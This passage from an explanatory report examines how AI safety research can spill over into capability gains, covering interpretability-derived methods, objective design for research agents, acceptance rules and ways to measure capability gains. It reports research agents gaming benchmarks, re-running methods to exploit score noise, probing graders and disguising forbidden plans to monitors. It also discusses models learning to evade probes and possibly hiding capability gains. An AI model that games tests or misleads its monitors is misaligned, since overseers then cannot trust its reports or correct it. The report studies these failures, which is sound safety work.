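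Gated attention has stronger results. After a head computes its weighted average, a gate multiplies the result by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so it can reduce the head's output to near zero when that output isn't useful. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the best gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. A simpler gate with 1.6 million extra parameters lowered perplexity to 5.792, while adding 400 million parameters elsewhere in the model lowered it only to 5.964. Gating also made training steadier and added less than 2% to running time. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

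Other developers have confirmed the advantage and adopted the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a controlled comparison on a 100-billion-parameter model, where the average benchmark score was 64.4 with gates and 62.5 with a sink token. The developers chose gates. Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 also use gated attention. Nobody seems to have established whether Kimi K3 is free of sinks at its full context length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a test but has no results for the released model yet.

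Interpretability's contribution to gating is debatable. Gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and Qiu and colleagues began by systematically comparing places to put them. Research on attention sinks helped them explain the improvement, but they might well have found it without that research.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each training example, an approach its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls "intentional design". For example, a model trained on correct arithmetic written in pirate slang will get better at arithmetic but also start talking like a pirate. An interpretability tool can split the change that an example would make to the model into labelled parts, such as "arithmetic" and "pirate speech", and the developer can choose which to keep. Simply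 deleting the pirate part fails because the data still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire's principle is therefore to change what training rewards rather than work against the training process.

The company presents this as alignment work, but it also expects models to learn from far fewer examples. If they do, that will be a general efficiency gain.

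Its main published demonstration is narrower. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucination in Gemma 3, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check factual claims using web search, then trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal states) to predict those verdicts. When a probe flags a claim, the model must maintain, retract or correct it. More probes score the response, and reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards.

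The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted, 13 from retracting or correcting claims, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer, which led the model to make fewer false claims in the rest of it. The original model, with the probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so monitoring the model as it writes accounts for much of the gain. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU. The same Gemini-based procedure produced the training labels and graded the results, so the same mistakes could affect both, although the team also checked examples by hand.

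The cost would interest a capability team most. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 with probes, versus an estimated $344,064 with Gemini and web search. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Cheap rewards for open-ended writing could extend it to many more tasks. Prasad and colleagues also hope to use the method to shorten code and reasoning without losing performance, which would clearly be relevant to capabilities.

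### Training against an interpretability tool

The usual objection to this approach is that a model trained to satisfy a probe may learn to evade it, ruining a tool that safety researchers hope to use to detect deception. In Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, the host cites OpenAI's research as a warning. When OpenAI penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, cheating fell at first but later returned, and the model no longer wrote down its plans.

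Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, agrees that the method fails when training can follow the probe's signal back into the model, because the model's internal states then shift to where the probe can't detect them. Goodfire instead runs the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training can influence the reward only through the text it writes, and the score it receives doesn't reveal how the probe works. McGrath argues that in this setting learning not to hallucinate is easier than learning to fool the probe. The signal remained reliable over billions of tokens of training, and the probe still worked on the trained model. When the team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before the probe failed.

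This is good evidence for hallucination, where a web search provides an independent check. Goodfire is more cautious about deception, which has no such check. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, wouldn't currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive, and acknowledges that the research organisation FAR AI found setups in which models did learn to evade probes. McGrath thinks nobody should use the techniques in a frontier training run until tests show that auditors can still find problems afterwards.

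Goodfire also suggests keeping some tools for training and others for testing. This separation might be incomplete because, as Goodfire concedes in its essay, the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts. It would also work only if everyone who trained the model respected it. A capability team can measure shorter code or fewer errors directly, so it would have little reason to care whether a probe for deception still worked. If the team used Goodfire's method carelessly, it could speed up capability work while damaging a safety tool.

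### The dispute over the track record

In an online discussion of H3, AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan argued that although authors had credited interpretability for capability advances before, none of those advances, as far as he knew, had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or persisted as models grew. He cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power usually beat clever built-in structure. But he didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything, because a single lasting advance could matter a great deal.

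A rival view is that understanding a network helps people align it and improve it about equally. Another participant was more pessimistic because they saw capability as the easier problem, with more people working on it.

Chan's claim was reasonable when he made it, but models from 2025 and 2026 contradict its strong version. OpenAI put a learned sink into gpt-oss and cited the research behind it, and leading open-weight models use descendants of H3. A weaker version still holds, because the sink term brings a small and disputed benefit, gating might have arrived without interpretability, and many other ideas came between H3 and Qwen3.8. Interpretability has not produced a large jump at the frontier in any known case, though some adoptions in closed models are probably not public.

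The cases don't support "equal measure" very well either. Findings about induction heads, retrieval heads and attention sinks mostly led to more efficient or better models, which isn't surprising, since attention accounts for much of the computing resources needed to process long texts. But Su and colleagues also list reducing hallucination and improving safety among the uses of sink research, and the August agents' best method against sycophancy relied on activation steering, an interpretability technique. The balance seems to depend on the finding, and nobody has measured it across the field.

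Whether a finding counts as spillover also depends on where it came from. Of the attention findings, only induction heads came from a company's safety-motivated research. The engineers who exploited sinks and retrieval heads were looking for efficiency from the start. These cases therefore show that knowledge of a model's internals can be valuable to capability teams, but they are weaker evidence of how often those teams get it from safety researchers.

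### When agents do the interpretability work

No published example from 2026 seems to show an agent discovering something about a model's internals that then made a model faster or more capable. The nearest cases are the August steering method and the April agents' highest-scoring method, both of which incorporated known interpretability techniques. Goodfire plans to invest heavily in interpretability agents and expects them to become strong.

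Automated agents would probably mainly shorten the time between a finding and its use. H3 appeared within a year of the work on induction heads, and gpt-oss almost two years after the first paper on attention sinks. In each case, one group published a finding and another noticed a use for it. An agent could find an unusual attention head, think of a way to exploit it and test the idea in a single run.

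Computing power would limit this. DuoAttention's sorting procedure needs eight processors for a few hours, well within the computing budget of the agents that worked on larger models in August. But gated attention had to be trained into the model from the start, and testing it involved training many variants on 400 billion tokens each. Agents can propose such experiments quickly, but running them would still take as much computing power. Most of the changes that reached leading models also required heavy computation, so scarce hardware may delay the most valuable spillovers even when ideas are plentiful.

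Findings about a model's internals may also be harder to recognise as capability-relevant than a new training method, which comes with a score and an obvious use. For example, the finding that most attention heads in a model ignore the middle of a text seems purely descriptive until someone realises that the cache may not need to store that part of the text for those heads.

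## Choosing research directions and objectives that yield fewer capability gains

People may not recognise a capability-relevant finding, so a company has a reason to make such findings rarer. It can do this before a run starts by choosing which problem the agents work on, what score they try to raise, which methods and data they may use, and when they stop. Each restriction also means losing some safety research. No published work appears to measure how many capability gains any of these restrictions prevents, so the evidence is mostly about how much safety research is lost and whether agents follow the restrictions.

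### Which problem to assign

A simple way to screen research problems is to ask whether a capability team would want them solved for its own reasons. It clearly would for two of the April tasks, judging mathematical solutions and judging code. Reducing reward hacking is a mixed case, because a coding agent that does its task instead of gaming the tests is safer but also more useful for capability research. Getting a model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested matters a great deal to safety evaluators and has little other use.

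Agents can also work on problems other than training methods. Chen and colleagues suggest using them to improve AI control protocols (procedures for catching a model that is trying to do harm) and to turn a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation. Either would probably be less useful to a capability team than a new training method.

The test makes more sense, though, as a way to choose between problems of similar importance than as a strict rule. Weak-to-strong training is hard to study without training better judges, and a company that avoided every such problem would give up some of the most important alignment research.

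### What score to optimise

Suppose method A raises a safety score by 20 points and a capability score by 6, while method B raises safety by 15 and leaves capability unchanged. The objective determines which method ranks higher.

The simplest objective is the safety score alone, which favours A and also rewards methods that badly damage the model. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single jailbreak benchmark, a separate check rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the safety gap, while the accepted ones closed only 28.6%. In the worst case, a model complied with 6% of harmless requests.

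A floor on capability deals with that problem by rejecting methods that do too much damage. The August capability gate is a floor that catches only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points and sets no limit on gains. A and B would both pass, so A would still win. A floor may even push agents towards capability gains, because an agent whose method harms capability has to find something that offsets the harm. The agent that added on-policy distillation to the August survey recommended one version of it as a way to "buy back capability margin" with few resources.

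To make agents avoid capability gains, the objective has to charge for them:

score = S − k × max(0, C)

Here S is the change in safety, C is the change in capability, and k sets the price of each point of capability gained.

| Objective | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 20 | 15 | A |
| Safety with a floor on capability | 20 | 15 | A |
| Penalty with k = 0.5 | 17 | 15 | A |
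| Penalty with k = 1 | 14 | 15 | B |

The ranking flips where 20 − 6k = 15, which gives k = 5/6. A company that sets k at 5/6 is willing to give up five points of safety to avoid six points of capability. No experiment can determine the right value, because it depends on how much harm the company thinks a capability gain does. A value chosen for one problem may make no sense for another, since a point on a sycophancy benchmark isn't worth the same as a point on a deception benchmark.

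The max(0, C) term prevents a method from earning points by making the model less capable, but it also means that lost capability isn't penalized. A method that gained 22 points of safety by refusing most requests, and lost 30 points of capability, would score 22 and beat both A and B at any k. The penalty therefore needs to be combined with a limit on how much capability a method can lose. It also requires an accurate value of C. If A's true capability gain were 4 points, the ranking of A and B would flip at k = 1.25 instead of 0.83.

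### How an agent could get around the penalty

Penalising measured capability gains favours methods whose gains the measurements miss, even if the agent doesn't intend this. If a team scores 150 methods with this penalty and keeps the best one, selection alone will produce this effect.

The gain could shift to an ability the tests leave out. The August gate doesn't test coding, for example, so a method that improved coding would get no penalty. If C is an average over several tests, a method could also offset a six-point gain on one test with a six-point loss on another.

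The gain could also stay in the model but not appear on the test. Chen and colleagues let models write out their reasoning on the mathematics test because accuracy collapses in models this small when they must answer immediately. A method that trained a model to answer briefly could therefore hide an improvement in mathematics. Anyone who later prompted or trained the model to reason at length could recover that improvement.

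August's agents sometimes tried to game their tests and mislead their monitors. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. Ten used training data that copied a benchmark's format. In one of these, the agent imitated the instruction-following test from the capability gate, then planned to describe the data to the monitor as generic. In eight cases, an agent disguised a forbidden plan. One reasoned about its training examples, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of these attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. But these agents were trying to look more capable on the gate, whereas a penalty for capability gains would give them a reason to look less capable, which is probably easier.

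Detailed feedback makes scores easier to game. In April, Wen and colleagues found agents changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. An agent that received an exact penalty after every submission could similarly learn which capability gains the penalty detects. It would be safer to keep some capability tests secret and apply them only to the finalists.

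Monitors that read an agent's full record would help, but they miss a lot. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes HackBench, a set of 169 long research records in which an agent cheats, mostly because the researchers inserted the cheating. In the median record, one command out of 264 is part of the cheating. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 at identifying the cheating commands, on a measure that penalizes both missed cheating and false alarms. An agent hiding a capability gain might be even harder to catch, because each step could look like ordinary safety research.

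Even an agent that never cheats could avoid the penalty while producing a highly capability-relevant finding, because C measures the trained model, not the method. If the best August method against sycophancy had left every capability score unchanged, the penalty would have been zero, but a capability team could still have adapted the method. The penalty can reduce capability externalities, but it does much less to limit spillover.

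### How ReSI accepts or rejects an update

*ReSI*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, gives an example of a working acceptance rule. The system attacks a model with several automated jailbreaking methods and collects the attacks that succeed. A research agent then tries different ways to train the model to resist them, first in small pilots and then at full scale. The system accepts one update per round, and the updated model becomes the next target.

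An update has to pass three conditions:

- the model resists more attacks than it did at the start of the round
- its rate of complying with harmless requests is no more than 3 percentage points below the original model's
- its instruction-following score is no more than 3 points below the original model's

Among the updates that pass, the rule selects the one with the largest safety gain. This makes it a safety score with a floor, so it would choose method A over method B. It neither limits nor penalizes capability gains. It also does not include knowledge or reasoning, which the researchers measured only afterwards. One of the four models, Ministral, lost 5 points on the reasoning test GPQA-Diamond without violating the rule.

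The other three models scored higher on that test after training. Qwen's score rose from 83.84% to 86.87%, but that is a gain of only six questions on a 198-question test. Two rival safety methods raised Qwen's score by about the same amount. *ReSI* warns that single runs can't establish statistical significance, and these results are weak evidence that the search produces capability gains.

Qwen's scores show why the definition of C matters. Qwen gained 3.0 points on GPQA-Diamond but lost 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 1.3 on instruction following. Defining C as the average change gives 0.3 points and almost no penalty, while defining it as the largest single gain gives 3.0 points. The second definition is harder to game by offsetting gains on one benchmark with losses on others, but it also penalises more random noise.

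In every round, the rule compares the model's instruction following and harmless compliance with the original model's, so small losses can't build up unnoticed. A limit on capability gains would need the same fixed reference. If each round were compared only with the previous one, a limit of 3 points per round would allow four rounds of 2 points each, for a total gain of 8 points.

If a check shows that instruction following has dropped too far, the agent can add ordinary instruction data, starting at 15% or 20% of the training mix, or it can halve the learning rate or the number of training steps. Adding the data might raise capability, while halving either setting mostly limits how much training changes the model, so a team that wanted fewer capability gains could tell its agents to try halving first.

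### Which methods and data to allow

Chen and colleagues banned copying from stronger models so that safety gains would come from the agents' own methods. The ban also ruled out one of the easiest ways to make a small model more capable. It doesn't seem to have stopped progress, since 74% of the methods used text written by the target model.

Banning training methods hurts performance much more. The agents working on sycophancy did far worse when they could use only standard fine-tuning, even though they could train on any permitted data and proposed more methods than in any other run. Once they could also use self-distillation, they recovered most of the lost performance, and 84% of the methods that passed the capability gate used it.

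Self-distillation is also easy to adapt for capability work. If that pattern holds elsewhere, banning the most capability-relevant methods would remove many of the best safety methods. The evidence is limited, though, and a ban might do less harm to safety research on other failures. Limits on data still look like the better first step because they seem likely to hinder safety research less.

### When to stop

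Agents that search longer have more chances to make capability-relevant discoveries. Chen and colleagues checked how much the later safety gains in August were worth, using the Petri audit, which rates a model's harmful behaviour in conversation from 1 to 10.

For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 2.5, and the winner reduced it to 2.1. For deception, a mid-leaderboard method reduced the score from 7.5 to 5.4, and the winner did no better, at 5.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures, and they think the gains may continue more slowly at the top.

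A company could run an audit like this every few hours and stop the agents when the audit score levels off, even if the benchmark scores are still rising. This would probably save computing time and leave fewer findings to review, but the agents might stop before finding a method that works much better on larger models.

### Whether agents follow the directions they receive

All of these choices assume that people can steer the agents. Three experiments tested human or assigned direction, and at first sight they disagree.

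In April, Wen and colleagues gave each agent in a team of nine a different, loosely worded research direction, and ran another team of nine with no assigned directions. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. Its agents kept exploring a wider range of approaches than the undirected agents, which soon converged on a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

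In August, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an idea written by an experienced researcher and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own ideas. The agents given the researcher's idea had to implement it faithfully before changing it, but could drop it if another approach clearly worked better. The two groups reached similar scores.

A further test on jailbreaks compared teams given no human idea, one shared idea or five different ideas, with seven runs of each. Again, human ideas didn't help. Five different ideas broadened the search at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, nearly all methods from every kind of team belonged to the same family.

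*Aligning Autoresearch*, by researchers at Meta, found that human direction made a large difference when an agent had to create a benchmark. The benchmark had to be valid and difficult for AI systems, so lower scores were better. Working alone, the agent produced a test on which its own model scored 90 out of 100. For a benchmark on whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms, a one-sentence instruction lowered the score only to 84.4, while a detailed specification with selected sources lowered it to 43.5. When progress on another benchmark stalled, three instructions from a person during the run lowered the score to 64.2, compared with 88.1 in a copy of the run that continued without them.

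These comparisons have weaknesses. The agent working alone also chose its own subject, so the benchmarks differ in more than the amount of guidance. The detailed specification always came with selected sources, so either one could explain the improvement.

The results can still all be right, because people supplied different things in each study. In August, the agents had benchmarks that defined progress, so they could test a researcher's idea and replace it with a better one. In the Meta study, the agent's task was to decide what to measure, and no score could show whether its question was worth asking. April's directions mainly kept the agents from converging on the same approach, which seems to have helped on a problem with no dominant solution. On jailbreaks, the agents settled on one family of methods without any apparent loss. The April study also had only one team per condition, so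 some of the difference could be luck.

The August results suggest that a company trying to avoid capability gains can start agents on a lower-risk idea with no apparent downside, but the agents may abandon it within hours. Standing rules look more reliable. Chen and colleagues tested one by rejecting every proposal that an AI judge considered too predictable. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Their benchmark scores matched or beat those of the unrestricted runs. In the Petri audit, however, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

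A judge could screen proposals for capability relevance in the same way. Unlike the numerical penalty, it would examine the method itself, so it could flag a technique even if it left the model's scores unchanged. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the judge would have to handle agents that disguise their plans.

### The case for allowing some capability gains

Some alignment researchers think safety work should deliberately speed up certain capabilities. The fuzzier parts of alignment require careful reasoning about questions with no known answers to check against. If AI systems acquired that skill before more dangerous ones, people could hand over difficult safety research while the systems were still fairly weak. A penalty on all capability gains would steer agents away from developing this skill.

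Too much caution would also discard useful safety methods. Choosing B over A gives up a quarter of A's safety gain. B might also never reach users, because a company may be more willing to adopt a safety method that also improves its product. If Carlsmith is right to be fairly unconcerned about spillover, the company would give up these safety benefits for very little.

The main reply is that the same weaknesses in models hold back both safety and capability research. Capability researchers also need sound judgement on questions without clear answers, so a model that improves at one kind of research will probably improve at the other. Narrow techniques can also lead to broader capability gains. Asking a model to think step by step began as a prompting trick and later helped lead to models trained to reason at length. Faster capability progress also leaves less time for work that better models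 can't speed up much, such as negotiating a pause or developing ways to verify how countries use their computing power.

An excellent research agent is also of limited use for alignment if people can't tell whether it is being honest, and current models still flatter users and cheat on tests. If reasoning ability is going to improve anyway, safety researchers may do more good by making the agents trustworthy. However, the same assumption weakens the case for avoiding capability gains, because a capability that is about to arrive anyway does less harm if it arrives slightly early.

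The claim that spillover is negligible is hard to reconcile with the case for speeding up these skills. If large improvements in reasoning are easy to find because companies have neglected them, then capability teams have probably missed them and would benefit from them. If the easy improvements have already been found, safety researchers are unlikely to find many more.

Both sides' arguments are reasons to distinguish between capabilities rather than penalise them all equally. A company could decide before a run that a skill such as recognising when an answer is uncertain counts towards S, while gains in coding or mathematics count towards C. It could also set k low enough that the penalty acts as a tie-breaker between methods with similar safety gains. At k = 0.2, method A scores 18.8 and still beats B, but would lose to a method that gained 19 points of safety and no capability.

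## Measuring how much one safety result raises capability

A company needs to know how large a capability gain is before it can penalise it or decide what to do about it, but small gains are hard to measure. A safety method that raised a model's maths score by two points might interest a capability team, but the capability tests in the August study were far too small to detect a gain of that size.

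### From a baseline to an estimate

Comparing a model's scores before and after safety training can overstate how much the method raised capability, because almost any extra training can change the scores. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to improve finished models, describes an experiment in which a small model learned to solve coding puzzles by training on a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% with unchecked solutions, and from 7.5% to 38.2% with solutions that a Python interpreter had checked, so checking accounted for 16.7 points of the 30.7-point gain. For a safety method, a fair control would be a second copy of the model, trained for just as long on ordinary data.

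Both copies should then take the same safety and capability tests, with the same limits on answer length and number of attempts, because a model can often score higher by using more computing power on each question. One agent system in the survey used about 80 times as much as the plain model. If a safety method makes a model reason at greater length, the model's maths score may rise, but each answer will also take more computing power. The estimate should include both changes.

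The next step is to repeat the training with different random seeds, because two runs of the same method don't produce identical models. Some agents have exploited this variation. Of the 39 August methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating, 26 came from agents that re-ran an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

The researchers should then try the method on at least one larger model. The April agents' label-correction method worked on small models but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.0, and a method could also do nothing for a small model but help a large one. Finally, the researchers should express the gain in a unit that can be compared across tests.

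### Compute-equivalent gain

Two points on a maths test and two points on a knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring both by the extra training that would have achieved the same thing. They call this the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), and calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
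2. Measure its performance with the new method added.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the method would need to perform that well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A CEG of 5 means that the method helps as much on that test as training with five times the compute.

The third step is the difficult one, since nobody trains a series of large models just to evaluate one method. Researchers usually read C′ off an existing trend instead. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the formula is

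CEG = 10^(g / s)

where g is the method's gain in points and s is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Suppose a safety method adds 2 points on a test where ten times the compute adds 10. Its CEG is 10^0.2, or about 1.6. If the measured gain could be wrong by 2 points either way, the CEG could be anything from 1 (no gain) to 2.5.

Now suppose the same 2-point gain comes from a test where ten times the compute also adds only 2 points. The CEG rises to 10, although the method's effect on the score is the same. Davidson and colleagues warn about this problem, which arises whenever extra compute barely raises scores on a test. The CEG is also undefined for tasks that no unassisted model can do, because no value of C′ exists.

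The survey used published results and ran no experiments. It mostly looked for cases where a smaller model with some technique beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower limit on the CEG. Most of the techniques had an estimated CEG above 5, and some above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. One estimate instead used the trend in scores as pre-training compute increased. Training a maths verifier on every reasoning step, instead of only on final answers, added about 8 points. A model pre-trained with roughly 200 times more compute scored 20 points higher, so the CEG was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

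The most relevant entry is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as alignment work. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined it with training on human demonstrations. The CEG was above 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred the model's replies, above 130 on three language benchmarks, and 1 (no gain) on many others. The first figure overstates the gain because the training optimised for those same preferences. Even without it, the CEG ranges from 1 to more than 130 depending on the benchmark. A single average would hide this range, so it makes more sense to report a CEG for each benchmark and to choose the benchmarks before seeing any results.

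Long extrapolations are also unreliable. For one combination of maths training and majority voting, the logarithmic trend gave a CEG of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of their trend-based figures implausibly high. A gain of a few points needs a much shorter extrapolation, so the formula is probably more reliable for most safety findings. The survey's values describe models from 2023 and earlier and may have changed since. Even at the time, the CEG of asking a model to reason step by step was lower with newer models than with those in the original paper.

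### Reporting safety and capability together

The idea of measuring a safety method's effects on both safety and capability is older than research agents. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended that researchers first measure how much a method advances its safety goal, then measure its effect on things that tend to improve with general capability, such as image recognition accuracy or video game scores. A method that improves only the safety measure is clearly good for safety. If it also improves capability, its overall effect is less clear, because a more capable model may avoid some accidents but can also do more damage.

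Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the aim as a better safety-capabilities ratio, but they use the term loosely and advise reporting both changes. This avoids the problems that come from dividing one change by the other. A method that adds 15 points of safety and no capability would have an infinite ratio. If the measured capability change is 1 point, with an error of 2 points either way, the ratio could be 5, infinite or negative.

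They also point out that some safety scores improve as models become more capable. More accurate image classifiers, for example, tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in their training data. A method should therefore get credit only for improvement beyond what its accuracy gain predicts. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of accuracy goes with 0.8 points of anomaly detection. A method that adds 5 points of accuracy and 4 of detection has made the model no safer than its accuracy gain predicts. If another method adds 4 points of detection without changing accuracy, all 4 are differential progress.

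Both Chen and colleagues and *ReSI* report capability scores alongside safety scores, but they use the capability scores only to reject methods that harm capability, while the original worry was about methods that raise it.

### The Safetywashing correlations

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a developer can raise safety scores by training a bigger model and call the result safety progress.

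They start with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They rescale each benchmark to the same average and spread, then use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This combination accounts for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and a model's value on it is its capabilities score. The researchers then rank the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no relationship, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

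| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
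| HarmBench with TAP | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the benchmarks in the first four rows also measure capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability, and they found it hard to guess which ones. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading sentences to a set of language tasks to test how robust a model is, yet its correlation with capability (65.5%) was about the same as that of the original tasks (61.7%).

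These results are useful for choosing what agents should optimise. If a safety score closely follows capability, an agent can raise it by making the model more capable in general. Several of August's tests seem less vulnerable to this, since the agents working on power seeking and jailbreaks used MACHIAVELLI and HarmBench. April's problem seems more vulnerable, because Ren and colleagues found that scores on two data sets from research on supervising stronger models correlated strongly with capability. *ReSI* uses the hardest subset of one of them, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, as an ordinary reasoning test.

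The percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they can change. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that researchers selected because models at the time got them wrong, may once have measured something separate from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%.

### Why a correlation says little about one method

A correlation of this kind compares different models, which vary in size, data and much else. It doesn't show what happens when someone applies one method to one model.

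Ren and colleagues give a good example themselves. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated confidence is from what turns out to be true, and lower is better. For a model that states the same confidence every time, it comes to

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first part measures calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The second part depends only on accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time but always states 90% confidence. Its score is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. If a safety method lowers its stated confidence to 70%, the score falls to 0.21 because the model is better calibrated, though no more accurate. A more capable model that is right 80% of the time and still states 90% confidence would score 0.17, a larger improvement, despite still being overconfident.

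Differences in Brier score across models come mostly from differences in accuracy, so the score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. It can still be fair to use the score to compare calibration methods on a single model. A researcher who rejected every method that improved a highly correlated benchmark would reject the first method above, even though it added no capability.

A low correlation between a safety test and capability doesn't guarantee that methods that improve the test score will be of no use for capability work. Sycophancy has one of the most negative correlations in the table, yet the best August method against it is also one of the easiest to adapt for capability work. Because the correlation describes the test and not the method, the method's effect on capability has to be measured by comparing the model before and after it is applied.

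### The August capability gate

Chen and colleagues made that measurement for every method they scored. They ran each trained model on the same three tests: 300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 school maths problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions. The evaluator computed a 95% confidence interval for each score and rejected the method if the trained model's whole interval lay below the untrained model's on any test.

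Large losses can pass under this rule. With 200 questions, a model that scores 70% has an interval of about 6.4 points on either side, so two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are nearly 13 points apart. On the 300 MMLU questions, the distance is slightly smaller. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points. Even a method that causes a true drop exactly at the threshold will pass about half the time. By the same arithmetic, a 200-question test would detect a true drop four times in five only if the drop were around 17 points.

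In return, the chance that the gate rejects a harmless method by accident is at most about 3 in 1,000 per test. That is a sensible choice if the aim is to catch models that training has ruined, and the gate does catch those. In the week-long search on a 72-billion-parameter model, which used the same three tests, the four submissions with the highest safety scores all failed the maths test.

The best methods for the ten failures changed capability as follows:

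- MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten.
- GSM8K scores stayed level or rose for seven. The score fell by 10 points for reward hacking and by 5 for social bias.
- IFEval scores fell for all ten, by between 9.5 and 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination.

None of these falls was large enough for the gate to reject the method, but together the IFEval results are unlikely to be due to chance. If rises and falls were equally likely, all ten results would be falls about once in a thousand times. The true probability is somewhat higher because some of the ten share a starting model and so a baseline score. Safety training in this study very probably made models worse at following instructions, and the gate could not show this because it assesses each method separately.

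The largest falls were also close to the maximum the gate allowed. This may be a coincidence, but something similar happened in the searches on larger models, where another gate limited how often a model could refuse harmless requests. The winning submission on the 32-billion-parameter model was exactly at the limit, and the winner on the 72-billion-parameter model was within it by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Agents that search under a limit seem to use all that the limit allows. If a company set a maximum capability gain, many methods would probably come in just below it.

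### Adding an upper limit

The August gate has no such maximum. The simplest change would be to apply the rule in both directions and flag a method when its interval lies entirely above the baseline's. But that would detect only very large gains. On the trend used earlier, ten times the training compute adds 10 points, and this gate would usually miss a method that gained as much.

Smaller gains need many more questions. If two models answer separate sets of questions, the number that each has to answer is roughly

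n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the baseline accuracy and d is the gain to detect. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real gain. For a 2-point gain from a baseline of 70%, the answer is about 8,200 questions per model. Halving the gain quadruples the number, so a 1-point gain needs about 33,000. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, which is enough for the first case. GSM8K's has only about 1,300, and IFEval has fewer than 600 prompts.

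Most of the noise in the calculation above comes from one model happening to get an easier set of questions than the other. Giving both models the same questions removes that noise. Suppose both models answer the same 2,000 questions. Both are right on 1,320 and both are wrong on 480, so those 1,800 questions don't show which model is better. On the other 200, only the trained model is right 120 times and only the baseline is right 80 times. If the method had no effect, each model would be right on about 100 of those 200, with a standard deviation of about 7. The trained model's 120 is nearly three standard deviations above 100, so its gain of 40 questions, or 2 percentage points, is probably real.

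The saving depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right:

| Questions that only one model gets right | Questions needed to detect a 2-point gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 970 |
| 10% | about 1,950 |
| 20% | about 3,900 |
| Separate questions for each model | about 8,200 |

A light round of safety training should leave most answers unchanged, so it belongs near the top of the table. A method that changes the model's style of reasoning could be much further down.

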